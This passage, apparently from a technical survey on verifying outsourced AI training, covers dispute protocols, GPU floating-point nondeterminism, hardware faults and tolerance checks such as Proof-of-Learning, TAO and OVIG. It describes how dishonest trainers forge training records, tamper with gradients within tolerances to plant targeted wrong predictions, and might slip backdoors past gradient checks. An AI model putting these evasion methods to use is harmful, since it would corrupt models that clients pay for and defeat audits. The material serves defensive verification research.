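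Arun and colleagues mention both methods, and propose treating trainers who return the same output as one party. Nehab and Teixeira point out a flaw in tournaments that group parties this way. Suppose A and C both return the correct final hash, and B returns a wrong one. If C answers for the pair, C can deliberately send a false intermediate hash and lose to B, which eliminates the correct result. A therefore cannot let C represent it.

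The remedy is to have each party commit at the start to the root of a Merkle tree over the state hashes of its entire computation. The referee groups parties by this root. All members of a group have committed to the same history, so none of them can give a false answer that differs from it. Hashing every state would be too slow for long computations, so Nehab and Teixeira begin with widely spaced states and let the groups split again whenever the referee asks for more detail.

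In a test on a computation of about ten billion instructions, one honest party won against 300 dishonest ones in 128 minutes, with all the participants running on a single server.

The same precaution would work with Verde's levels of checkpoints. The trainers would submit a root over their 20 widely spaced hashes along with the result, and the referee would group the trainers by root. *Verde Verification System In Production*, a later description by Gensyn, the company behind Verde, combines the commitments for individual training steps in a higher Merkle tree and describes the search at both levels as a binary search over these commitments. However, a tree over every step would require a hash for every step, which the multi-level checkpoints were meant to avoid.

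### When a trainer stops answering

A trainer who is about to lose may stop replying. Verde's two search algorithms set no deadlines for replies, but the blockchain protocols do. In Truebit, a party that misses a deadline loses immediately. Nehab and Teixeira's protocol eliminates a whole group if none of its members answers in time. Any member may answer, so one who stays silent on purpose cannot make an honest member lose.

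A missed deadline is weaker evidence of cheating than a failed recomputation, because an honest trainer can lose its network connection. In *Dave* (2024), a later protocol for blockchain disputes, a party that runs out of time forfeits only the current match. Teutsch and Reitwießner warn that a false result could be accepted if someone blocked a party's messages to the referee. A client that acts as referee could ignore a trainer's answer and then refuse to pay, so trainers may prefer to exchange messages through a public record.

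Deadlines for training have to be generous. If one step takes ten seconds, re-running 400 steps takes 67 minutes on the original hardware and longer on a slower machine. Getting the input tensors for the final check is less of a problem. Both trainers have agreed on the tensors' hashes, so the honest trainer can supply the tensors if the other refuses.

### What Gensyn has deployed

Gensyn reports that it uses Verde and RepOps in Judge, its system for evaluating AI models. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes the first application as a prediction market. AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as the evidence appears piece by piece, and an early correct bet pays more than a late one. At the end, Judge evaluates the evidence and issues a decision. Several providers can run the same evaluation, and if their results differ, Verde finds the operator where they first diverge.

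Refereeing an evaluation is much easier than refereeing a training run. The weights don't change, so there is no backward pass, no optimizer and no chain of thousands of states to save. The referee mostly needs the protocol's second phase, the search through the operators. Judge therefore provides some evidence that this search and the reproducible arithmetic work outside the laboratory, but it doesn't test the multi-level checkpoints or the storage they require.

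There is less evidence for training. Arun and colleagues implemented the dispute protocol, but their benchmarks measure the speed of RepOps, and they calculated the re-execution and storage figures rather than measuring them. Gensyn describes Verde as also suitable for training and fine-tuning, and proposes a variant that needs less computation, in which one trainer does the whole run and a verifier repeats a randomly chosen interval. It lists this variant as an extension to Verde, separately from the deployment in Judge.

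## Why two honest training runs produce different numbers

Refereed delegation works only if honest trainers produce exactly the same bits, and with ordinary software they often don't. Most of the differences come from rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each value, so most additions introduce a small error, and the total error depends on the order in which the machine adds the terms.

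### Floating-point numbers

Neural networks compute with floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent $e$ and a fraction $m$ between 0 and 1, called the mantissa:

$$x = \pm\,(1 + m) \times 2^{e}$$

The exponent sets the size of the number and the mantissa its digits. The common formats divide their bits differently.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
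|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |

The gap doubles at every power of two. In FP16, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about a thousandth apart, but between 32,768 and 65,504 they are 32 apart. If the result of an addition falls into a gap, the computer rounds it to the nearest number it can store. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show what this can do with the FP16 numbers $a = 65504$, $b = -65504$ and $c = 1$:

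$$(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1$$

$$a + (b + c) = 65504 + (-65504) = 0$$

The exact value of $b + c$ is −65503, which FP16 cannot store. The nearest values it can store are −65504 and −65472, so the computer rounds to −65504 and loses the 1. Adding $a$ and $b$ first gives 0, and adding $c$ then gives 1.

More bits make the error smaller without removing it. Each addition returns

$$\mathrm{fl}(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u$$

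where $u$ is about 0.4% for BF16 and 0.000006% for FP32. A different order of additions produces different values of $\delta$, and often different final bits.

### How a GPU arranges a sum

Training is mostly multiplication and addition. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products, and every gradient is a sum over the examples in a batch. A GPU runs each operation as a small program called a kernel, which divides the work among thousands of threads.

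Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, draw the reduction order, the order in which a kernel adds the terms, as a dependence tree. The leaves are the input numbers, each inner node is one addition, and the root is the result. Swapping the two inputs of an addition changes nothing, but regrouping the numbers does. In FP16, three trees over the numbers 65504, 1, −65504 and 1 give three results:

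$$((65504 + 1) - 65504) + 1 = 1$$

$$(65504 + 1) + (-65504 + 1) = 0$$

$$(65504 - 65504) + (1 + 1) = 2$$

The correct sum is 2. One thread adding from left to right gets 1. Two threads get 0 if each adds two neighbouring numbers, and 2 if each adds every other number.

Any tree that sums $n$ numbers contains $n-1$ additions, but its longest chain of dependent additions can range from about $\log_2 n$ to $n-1$. For 4,096 numbers, that chain is 4,095 additions long if one thread adds them in sequence and 12 if the tree is balanced. GPUs therefore tend to use broad trees, which they build in three stages. First, each thread adds the numbers it holds. Then the threads of a warp, a group of 32 on NVIDIA GPUs and 64 on AMD's data-centre GPUs, combine their partial sums. Finally, the warps of a block, a larger group with shared fast memory, combine theirs. Changing the number of threads, the numbers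 per thread or the number of warps can change the tree.

Programmers often leave a kernel's settings to an autotuner, which times many variants of the kernel and keeps the fastest. Variants that compute the same formula may produce different bits, so a small fluctuation in the timings can change the results after a restart.

Matrix multiplication is less sensitive to some of these settings than one might expect. In a plain matrix multiplication, one block computes a rectangular tile of the output, and every entry has its own running total. Yang and colleagues point out that changing the tile's shape moves entries between threads but doesn't change the order in which each total is added up. The result does depend on how many products the hardware adds in one instruction and whether the kernel splits the sum into parts.

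Kernels use a method called split-K to divide the sum when the output is too small to keep the whole GPU busy. Several blocks each add up one part, and the same kernel or a second one then adds the partial sums. Yang and colleagues tested cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, with a sum of 576 products on a GB300 GPU. They placed a large number, its negative and a tiny number at different positions and checked when the tiny number remained in the result. The pattern showed that cuBLAS had split the sum into three parts of 192 products each.

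cuBLAS picks a method from the dimensions of the matrices, so a different batch size can select a different tree. The library can also contain outright errors. In a test of 110,813 random matrix shapes, Yang and colleagues found 60 for which cuBLAS left out the end of a very long sum. An auditor with a different library would get a more accurate result there and still fail to match the trainer.

All these trees are repeatable if the same kernel runs again with the same settings, but atomic additions can change the order of summation from run to run. An atomic addition lets a thread add its contribution to a shared total as soon as it is ready, without losing other threads' contributions. The contributions arrive in the order the threads finish, which varies with memory delays and scheduling.

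The most important case is probably the backward pass of attention. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how hundreds of processing units inside a GPU each compute part of the same gradient and atomically add it to the total. Atomic floating-point additions are otherwise uncommon. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 AI-written kernels for common operations and found such additions in only one. But attention occurs in every layer of most language models, so its backward pass alone is enough to make two runs differ.

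### Causes other than the order of additions

Two machines can use the same summation tree and still get different results. One reason is the fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once, whereas separate multiply and add instructions round twice. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 is 1.5129, which rounds to 1.51. Subtracting 1.51 then gives 0, but the fused instruction gives 0.0029. The compiler usually decides which version the program uses.

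The accumulator, the register that holds a running total, can also differ between GPUs. GPUs have special circuits for multiplying small blocks of matrices, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, and the accumulators in these circuits don't always keep all the digits of an FP32 number. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that FP8 multiplication keeps 13 binary digits after the point on H100 and H200 GPUs but 25 on the newer B200. Tensor cores also differ in how many products they add at once and where they round or cut off digits. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), AMD's equivalent circuits handle such sums very differently from NVIDIA's.

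Badash and colleagues, whose system imitates NVIDIA's tensor cores on a CPU, give an example that needs only four products:

$$65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001 - 65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001$$

In an example from Badash and colleagues, two GPUs compute a sum in which large terms near 65504 cancel and two terms of 0.001 remain, so the exact answer is 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0. FP32 numbers near 65504 are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.001 there has no effect. The A100's result is what one would expect if the large terms cancel before the small ones are added, and the L40S's if both small terms are lost when added to large ones. However, Badash and colleagues also report that the tensor cores of these two GPU generations have the same internal structure, so the example doesn't show whether the circuits or the software around them cause the difference.

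Computers can only approximate functions such as exp and tanh. Attention uses exp to turn scores into weights, and some networks use tanh between layers. Libraries use different approximation formulas, whose results differ in the last digits, and compilers may replace a precise routine with a faster one.

Random numbers can cause much larger differences. Srivastava and colleagues generated random numbers from the same seed on five types of GPU. The results were identical for up to 40,960 numbers, but one GPU type began to deviate at 40,961 and another at 69,633, because PyTorch, the standard training software, generates long sequences in parallel. Dropout would then differ between trainer and auditor, so the researchers wrote a replacement function that generates long sequences in pieces of at most 40,960 numbers.

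### Sums across many GPUs

Large runs also divide each sum among GPUs. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) describes the main ways of doing this. In data parallelism, each GPU computes gradients for part of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications, and context parallelism splits long texts. Each method produces partial sums that the GPUs must then combine. The order in which NVIDIA's communication library NCCL combines them depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and how the GPUs are connected.

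Rhyner and colleagues ran a language model with eight billion weights on two GPUs and then on four. Repeating the run on two GPUs gave identical results, bit for bit, but moving to four changed some of the predicted words even before training began. With a 4-bit number format, 18 times as many predictions changed as with BF16. Such formats make training cheaper, so this problem may become more common.

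Some programs also compute different formulas when the number of GPUs changes. This happens in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each word to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. To prevent overload, the software often limits how many words each expert may take per machine. With more machines, the limit applies to smaller groups of words and may exclude different ones. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) found that after eight steps, such rules made two runs differ about 400 times as much as rounding alone did. By step 64, the two differences were equally large.

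### What deterministic settings cover

Whether a replay matches depends on how closely the auditor's set-up resembles the trainer's.

| What differs between the runs | Typical causes of a mismatch | What identical bits require |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as far as the user can tell | Atomic additions, autotuning | A repeatable order of additions |
| Batch size or number of GPUs | Different kernels, different partial sums | One order for every batch size and layout |
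| GPU model or manufacturer | Accumulators, tensor cores, exp routines, random numbers | The same order and the same rounding on every chip |

Batch size can change a model's output even when the model only generates text. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question repeatedly, with random sampling switched off. The answers varied mainly because the server had grouped the question with different numbers of other requests. An auditor would face the same problem when re-generating the rollouts of a reinforcement-learning run, or when processing training data in smaller portions because their GPU has less memory than the trainer's.

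Fixing the random seed is only a first step, and AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats it as a separate goal from bitwise determinism. PyTorch's deterministic mode goes further by replacing operations whose results can vary between runs with repeatable ones, and it stops with an error if it has no replacement. But Yang and colleagues note that PyTorch guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform.

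Users often also have to configure several libraries. For bitwise repeatable reinforcement learning, vLLM's *Reproducibility* tells them to remove one version of the attention software, fix the order in which NCCL adds, forbid nondeterministic kernels and fix a cuBLAS memory setting. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for large training runs, can also reproduce a run exactly, but only if the parallel layout is unchanged, as Xin notes.

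The overhead of deterministic training varies. Rhyner and colleagues list 2% for Megatron Core's deterministic mode. Qiang and colleagues found that forcing a fixed order in the backward pass of attention could reduce its throughput by up to 37.9%, because the processing units have to wait their turn. Rearranging the work recovered part of the lost throughput.

Standard settings mostly solve the case in the first row of the table, so they help if an auditor can rent the trainer's GPU model and copy its layout. They don't make an A100 and an H100 produce the same numbers. Fixing the order of additions wouldn't be enough to do that, because the two chips can round differently even when they add in the same order.

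### How tiny differences grow

Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between two runs after training step $t$. While it is small, it changes roughly as

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J_t\,\delta_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the rounding difference introduced at step $t$, and the matrix $J_t$ describes how much a small change in the current state changes the next one. If $J_t$ keeps amplifying the difference between the two runs, that difference grows exponentially.

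The optimizer can contribute to the difference between runs. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so even a weight with a tiny gradient can receive a full-sized update. If rounding flips the sign of such a gradient in the first step, the two runs move that weight in opposite directions.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly training runs diverge in a language model with one billion weights. They started three runs with identical weights, seeds, code and settings, but without deterministic mode. After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 weight tensors differed between any two runs, and the distance between the runs was 0.00025% of the size of the weights. After 100 steps, that distance had grown nearly 8,000-fold, to about 2%. Two runs on the same machine had diverged almost exactly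 as far as runs on different machines with the same GPU model. The loss, the error measure that engineers watch during training, agreed to four digits for at least the first six steps, so the divergence was not visible in the usual log at first.

Xin found a similar pattern in 80 small training runs. When two runs of a mixture-of-experts model with about 25 million weights differed only in their parallel layout, the difference between their predictions grew five-million-fold between steps 8 and 64, equivalent to doubling every two and a half steps. Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount, or using a different number of processor threads, had the same effect.

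The difference between the runs started growing in the router. If two experts have almost equal scores for a word, a rounding difference can send the word to the other expert, which then learns from it instead. In the first 16 steps, nearly all the routing decisions that changed were between experts with almost equal scores. After enough of these changes, the two runs' weights drifted apart, and decisions with larger score gaps began to change too.

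By the end of training, some runs had become almost as different as if they had used different seeds.

| Training run | What differed | Final difference |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, FP32 | Type of GPU | 0.8% of the weight distance between runs with different data orders |
| Xin, ordinary small language model, FP32 | Parallel layout | 12% of the difference in predictions between two seeds |
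| Xin, ordinary small language model, FP16 | Parallel layout | 58% of the same |
| Xin, mixture-of-experts model, FP32 or FP16 | Parallel layout | About 80% of the same |
| Chang and colleagues, one billion weights | Hardware and software | 94.4% of the weight distance between two seeds |

Srivastava and colleagues' 2024 figures come from A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. The weights of two models with the same seed were 1.1 apart on average, compared with 133.2 for models that had seen the data in a different order. The newer results suggest that this small gap doesn't carry over to today's large language models. Srivastava and colleagues used FP32 and models without a router, and Xin's results suggest that both choices keep runs closer together. Chang and colleagues' model also trained for 69,369 steps.

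The effect of a disturbance also depends on when it occurs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny disturbances reliably make runs diverge during an early, chaotic phase of training, and that this effect then fades quickly. Xin likewise found that switching to a new layout after 10% of the run changed the final model substantially, while switching after 84% barely changed it. However, the late switch also left less time for differences to grow.

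The diverging models are usually equally good, but they don't behave identically. In Xin's experiments, the final loss under all nine layouts stayed close to the range for different seeds. Chang and colleagues gave their original model and a same-seed rerun the same safety training, then tested which prompts could break through it. The two models' results correlated at 0.839, barely above the average of 0.814 for models with different seeds. Copies of one pretrained model correlated at about 0.98. A rerun can therefore be honestly trained and still differ from the original in ways the client might care about.

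### When the hardware is faulty

A defective chip can also make an honest run fail to match. Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware computes a wrong result without reporting an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that even rare faults matter when a training run uses thousands of GPUs.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs. It also cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini. At Meta's rate, a one-day job on eight GPUs would have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of such an interruption. The true rate of corruption is probably higher, because Meta's count includes only faults that somebody noticed.

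Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same models on these and on healthy machines. The software was deterministic, so the healthy machines all agreed exactly and any difference had to come from a fault. The faulty machines' error rates varied widely. In one test of the attention computation, the worst machine got almost 3% of the values wrong, while several others made no errors.

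Ma and colleagues compared pretraining on faulty and healthy machines. The loss looked nearly the same on both, but the weights drifted apart. One faulty machine matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450 and then quickly diverged. Most of the faulty machines drifted at similar rates, even though some made far more errors than others. The paper concludes that a fault mainly triggers the divergence and that training then amplifies it, much as it amplifies rounding differences.

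Hardware faults can also ruin a model. In one fine-tuning run, the loss jumped near the end and the finished model answered none of the test questions correctly. But a normal loss doesn't prove that the hardware worked correctly. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which simulated permanent GPU faults, also found runs in which the weights shifted substantially while the loss stayed close to normal.

An auditor can often tell a hardware fault from a rounding difference by repeating the disputed step on another machine with the same GPU model and deterministic settings. A rounding difference that comes from the type of GPU will reappear, while an error from one defective chip should not. Distinguishing a fault from deliberate tampering is much harder, because the trainer's committed result is wrong in both cases and a dishonest trainer can blame a defective GPU. The auditor's own GPU may also be the faulty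 one, so a single mismatch is weak grounds for an accusation.

Honest trainers can check for errors during the run. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, limited the damage from such errors by recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked suspicious. Exact reproducibility makes these checks easier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, lists finding hardware and software faults as one reason to train deterministically.

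### Why the dispute game convicts honest trainers

Rounding differences can affect every run on mismatched hardware, while silent data corruption affects a few runs. If two honest trainers use different GPU models, their weights will probably differ after the first step. Even a one-bit difference makes the hashes of those weights unrelated, so the referee cannot tell from the hashes how small the difference is.

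The referee then rules against whichever trainer's rounding differs from that of the referee's own machine, and against both if its GPU gives a third result. For this reason, Srivastava and colleagues write that the game always fails when the trainer's and auditor's weights diverge. Even two trainers using the same GPU model can have this dispute if they leave atomic additions enabled.

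## Accepting small differences between runs

The obvious alternative to comparing hashes is to compare the numbers themselves and accept a replay that comes close enough. In such a tolerance check, the auditor loads the trainer's committed state $S_t$, replays the next $k$ steps, and measures how far the result $\tilde S_{t+k}$ lies from the state that the trainer committed to:

$$d(\tilde S_{t+k},\, S_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

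The replay starts from the trainer's own state, so rounding differences build up over only $k$ steps. If $\delta$ is too small, the auditor will reject honest trainers whose GPUs round differently, and if it is too large, the auditor will accept tampering. The check can work only if the largest difference between honest runs is smaller than the smallest harmful deviation, and whether that is true depends a great deal on what the auditor measures.

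### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed an early check of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning*. They mainly wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove having trained it, but they also meant the check to be used on untrusted workers. The trainer saves a checkpoint of the weights every $k$ steps and records the settings, the examples in each batch and a signature of those examples. For each epoch (one pass through the data), a verifier later computes the distances between neighbouring checkpoints, replays the $Q$ largest jumps, and accepts them if each replay ends within $\delta$ of the recorded weights.

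Checking only the largest updates saves computation. Jia and colleagues also expected it to expose forgeries, because honest updates tend to be small and a forged record would probably contain at least one suspiciously large update.

To choose $\delta$, they compared the error $\varepsilon_t$ of an honest replay with a reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$, which separates two models that independent parties trained on the same data from different starting weights. The threshold has to lie between them:

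$$\max_t \varepsilon_t < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

Longer replays leave less room for setting a tolerance. For a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps, the error after replaying a single step was at most 0.1% of $d_{\text{ref}}$. When Jia and colleagues repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches, the error reached 95.5%, so the rerun ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. PyTorch's deterministic mode reduced the error to 57%, but it slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Replaying one epoch of 390 steps at a time kept the error below 57% without any deterministic settings.

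Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. They supported this by analysing several strategies and running experiments, but had no general proof.

### Why a fixed threshold failed

In the same year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged records that passed the check and took less computation than honest training. Their forger knew the final weights and could alter the training data. The forgeries worked because the verifier checks only whether a replay lands near the recorded weights, not whether an honest run could have produced the record. Honest training would reach almost none of the countless sets of weights that lie within $\delta$ of a replayed result.

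Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all seven designers of Proof-of-Learning, then broke the scheme more thoroughly in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that the attack by Zhang and colleagues depended on lenient settings. One experiment allowed 100 steps between checkpoints and a threshold of 10% of the reference distance, and the attack stopped working when Fang and colleagues cut both by a factor of ten. But they also produced forgeries that took much less computation and passed even when the verifier replayed every update.

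They traced part of the problem to the constant threshold. Rounding noise and the size of the updates both vary from step to step, so a threshold wide enough for the noisiest honest step is too wide for the others. Suppose the threshold $\delta$ is 0.05 and an honest update moves the weights by 0.01. An update of the same size in the opposite direction ends 0.02 away from the honest result, so it passes, although it makes the model worse at its task.

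Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, each step has a smallest threshold that still accepts a chosen share of honest results. Nobody knows how to compute it, because the noise depends on the trainer's hardware and software. As a partial remedy, they scale the threshold to the size of the update. If $g$ is the recorded update and $g'$ the replayed one, the verifier accepts when

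$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \cdot \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

In the example, $\alpha = 1$ lowers the threshold to 0.01, and the reversed update fails. With this value, the rule never accepts two updates that point more than 60 degrees apart. It stopped every attack known at the time, but 60 degrees still gives an attacker a lot of freedom, and Fang and colleagues don't claim that the rule is optimal.

The other weakness was that the verifier replayed only the largest updates. Replaying a sample can verify the whole run only if any invalid update would force at least one invalid update into the sample. Choosing the largest updates doesn't guarantee this, because the trainer can influence the size of each update and so may be able to keep invalid ones too small to be replayed. Drawing the sample at random after the trainer has committed removes this influence, but the verifier still doesn't check the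 steps outside the sample.

Such checks suit outsourced training somewhat better than ownership disputes, because the client fixes both the data and the settings in the declared procedure, whereas the forgers chose their own data or settings. But a trainer who uses the right data and settings can still move the committed weights anywhere within the threshold $\delta$ before the next interval starts.

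### Proven and measured tolerances for single operators

Checking smaller pieces of the computation allows much tighter thresholds. *TAO* narrows a dispute to one operator, much as Verde does, and has two ways of setting a separate tolerance for each operator.

The first follows from IEEE 754, the standard that specifies how computers round floating-point numbers. Each addition has a relative error of at most $u$, so the computed sum $\hat s$ of $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ can differ from the exact sum $s$ by at most

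$$|\hat s - s| \le \gamma_{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1 - ku}$$

This worst-case bound needs no measurements and covers every GPU that follows the standard, regardless of the order of addition. But it assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. For 4,096 numbers in FP32, it allows an error of 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values. If the errors are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel, and a probabilistic bound of about $4u\sqrt{n}$ holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. This bound allows an error of 0.0015% for the same sum, which is 16 times tighter, but it may not hold if the errors aren't independent.

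The second way is to measure the differences between GPUs. TAO ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU and recorded how far each operator's outputs differed. It summarised these differences by percentile. Half of an output's entries, for example, differ by less than the value at the 50th percentile. TAO then took the largest value at each percentile over all inputs and pairs of GPUs and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. Before this margin, the measured differences in language models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

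An attacker could try to exploit that gap. In TAO's experiments, the attacker knew all the tolerances and tried to change the model's answer by slightly altering the outputs of many operators at once, keeping each change within its tolerance. The table gives the highest success rate in any group of targets.

| Tolerance | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-8B (language model) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
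|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Measured, times three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured thresholds also raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs per model, but they require more trust than the theoretical bounds. Anyone can recompute a theoretical bound, so the provider can be convicted without a vote if a result falls outside it. If the result is inside the bound, a committee compares it with the measured thresholds and decides by majority.

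All of these tests concern inference, or running a finished model. TAO sketches an extension to training, in which the parties would first search the saved training states for the disputed step, but doesn't test it. It does test whether differences build up from layer to layer, and reports that they mostly stayed between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ from the first operators to the last. That test covers one pass through the model, while a training run feeds the result of each step into thousands of later ones.

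Mixture-of-experts models pose another difficulty, because rounding can make the router choose a different expert. TAO proposes a tie-break rule, fixed in advance, for scores that are almost equal. This may reduce the problem, but the rule needs a cut-off for "almost equal", and rounding can put two honest machines on different sides of it.

### Comparing gradients at the end of an interval

OVIG, by Su and colleagues, applies measured tolerances to training. It divides a run into intervals of $s$ steps, and members of a committee replay some of them on their own hardware. For each interval, a member does the following:

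1. Load the trainer's committed state at the start of the interval and replay the $s$ steps. This gives the weights $\tilde W$. The trainer's committed weights at the same point are $\hat W$.
2. Compute the gradient of the agreed loss at $\tilde W$ and again at $\hat W$, using the same batch and the same machine.
3. For each coordinate $j$ of the gradient, compute the absolute difference $\Delta_j$ and the relative difference $\rho_j$:

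$$\Delta_j = |g_j(\tilde W) - g_j(\hat W)|, \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\Delta_j}{\max(|g_j(\tilde W)|, |g_j(\hat W)|) + \epsilon}$$

4. Compute 23 percentiles of the absolute differences and 23 of the relative ones. The interval passes only if all 46 values stay within the boundary.

The committee never sees the gradients that the trainer used during the interval. It compares two sets of weights through the gradients they produce. For a small difference in weights,

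$$g(\tilde W) - g(\hat W) \approx H\,(\tilde W - \hat W)$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around these weights. A change in a direction where the loss curves sharply has a large effect on the gradient, while a change of the same length in a nearly flat direction has little. Su and colleagues count this as an advantage over plain weight distance, which takes no account of what a change does to the model.

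Comparing gradients could also miss backdoors. The batch used for the comparison normally contains no trigger, so if a backdoor changes the weights only in directions where the loss on ordinary data is nearly flat, the gradients on that batch will hardly change. OVIG's boundary may be tight enough to catch such a backdoor, but the published experiments don't include one.

The percentiles are meant to reveal large deviations in a few coordinates, which a single overall distance can hide. Computing them over all 24.9 million coordinates of a weight matrix took 7.3 seconds per checked step. Using a random sample of 200,000 coordinates was about 200 times faster and gave nearly the same percentiles. The trainer cannot predict the sample because it is drawn after the commitment. But if the gradients differed in only 100 coordinates, the sample would miss all of them 45% of the time.

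Before the job begins, a calibrator sets the boundary by training honestly for a short stretch and replaying that stretch on several types of GPU. Su and colleagues used nine NVIDIA models and one from AMD. For every coordinate, the calibrator keeps the largest difference in any replay, then takes the percentiles of these maxima. These percentiles form the raw boundary, which Su and colleagues multiply by three before using it.

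In their experiments, honest differences were largest early in training, so a boundary set from the first 100 steps also held later. Calibrating for longer changed the values they examined by at most 7.3%. Fang and colleagues' objection to constant thresholds still applies, since a boundary set during the noisy start is looser than necessary once the run has settled. The calibrator could also inflate the measurements, which would let more tampering through. OVIG therefore has the committee verify the calibration, which again requires an honest majority.

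### How often honest trainers fail

Su and colleagues calibrated the raw boundary on the first 100 steps of four kinds of training job and tested it on the next 3,000. The worst result was 13 false rejections (0.433%), in the job that trained an image generator.

They then tested whether a boundary from one job works for another. They applied the version with the safety factor of three to 1,000 new honest one-step intervals, all from fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights.

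| What changed after calibration | Highest false-rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Which layers the trainer fine-tuned | 0.1% |
| Maximum input length | 0.1% |
| The verifier's GPU | 0% |
| The dataset | 1.1% |

Su and colleagues found the 1.1% false rejection rate when they calibrated on mathematics problems and tested on general instructions. When they swapped the two datasets, there were no false rejections. A client should probably calibrate on its own data, although Su and colleagues present these rates as evidence that a boundary can be reused.

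These rates are per interval, and a single rejected interval can fail the whole job. If a committee checks 25 intervals, each with an independent 1.1% chance of a false rejection, an honest trainer fails the audit 24% of the time. At 0.055%, the average rate in these transfer tests, an honest trainer fails 1.4% of the time. It is therefore better to respond to a rejection with a second replay than with an immediate penalty, at least when the values exceed the boundary only slightly.

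### How well the check stops cheating

Su and colleagues first tested four fairly crude kinds of misconduct. The trainer used nine of the ten portions of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed in FP16 while claiming FP32, or altered the input slightly, for example by replacing one word fragment in a text. They tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals for each model and each of six interval lengths, from 1 to 4,000 steps. OVIG caught all the tampered intervals and rejected no honest ones. With one-step intervals, the absolute differences were typically 700 to 2.4 million times the boundary, depending on the model and the type of cheating.

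A cleverer trainer will stay just inside the boundary. In the adaptive attack, the trainer adds a second gradient to the honest one, which pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers:

$$g_{\text{attack}} = g_{\text{honest}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{target}}$$

The trainer makes $\lambda$ as large as the check allows, up to 1. For each model, Su and colleagues searched 10,000 unseen examples for correct predictions and picked the 100 where the runner-up answer scored closest to the correct one. They then used the attack to try to make the model predict the runner-up within 100 training steps.

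Without any check, the attack succeeded on 86% of targets for Qwen3-4B and on all targets for BERT-large and ResNet-152. Under OVIG, it succeeded on none. For the median Qwen3-4B target, the tampering that OVIG allowed produced about 1/71,000 of the shift needed to change the answer.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the unrestricted attack. In a separate experiment with 10,000 training steps, Su and colleagues changed all ten predictions they targeted in each of two models. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%, and Qwen3-4B's rose by 0.024 percentage points.

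They also ran the adaptive attack against three other checks. One was Proof-of-Training-Data (PoTD), which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced in 2023. It relies on models' tendency to memorise examples they have just seen. If the trainer really used the claimed data, the model's error on those examples should have fallen more than its error on held-out ones. This may reveal a trainer who used different data, but it didn't restrict the adaptive attack at all. The attack still succeeded on 86% of targets. RTTD, which compares models from several servers, let through the 64% already mentioned.

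Proof-of-Learning did better when the verifier compared weights after every step, and the attack on Qwen3-4B then failed completely. But honest runs drift further apart when the comparisons are less frequent, so the verifier has to widen the threshold, and the attack exploits the extra tolerance.

| Check | Model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
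| Proof-of-Learning | BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
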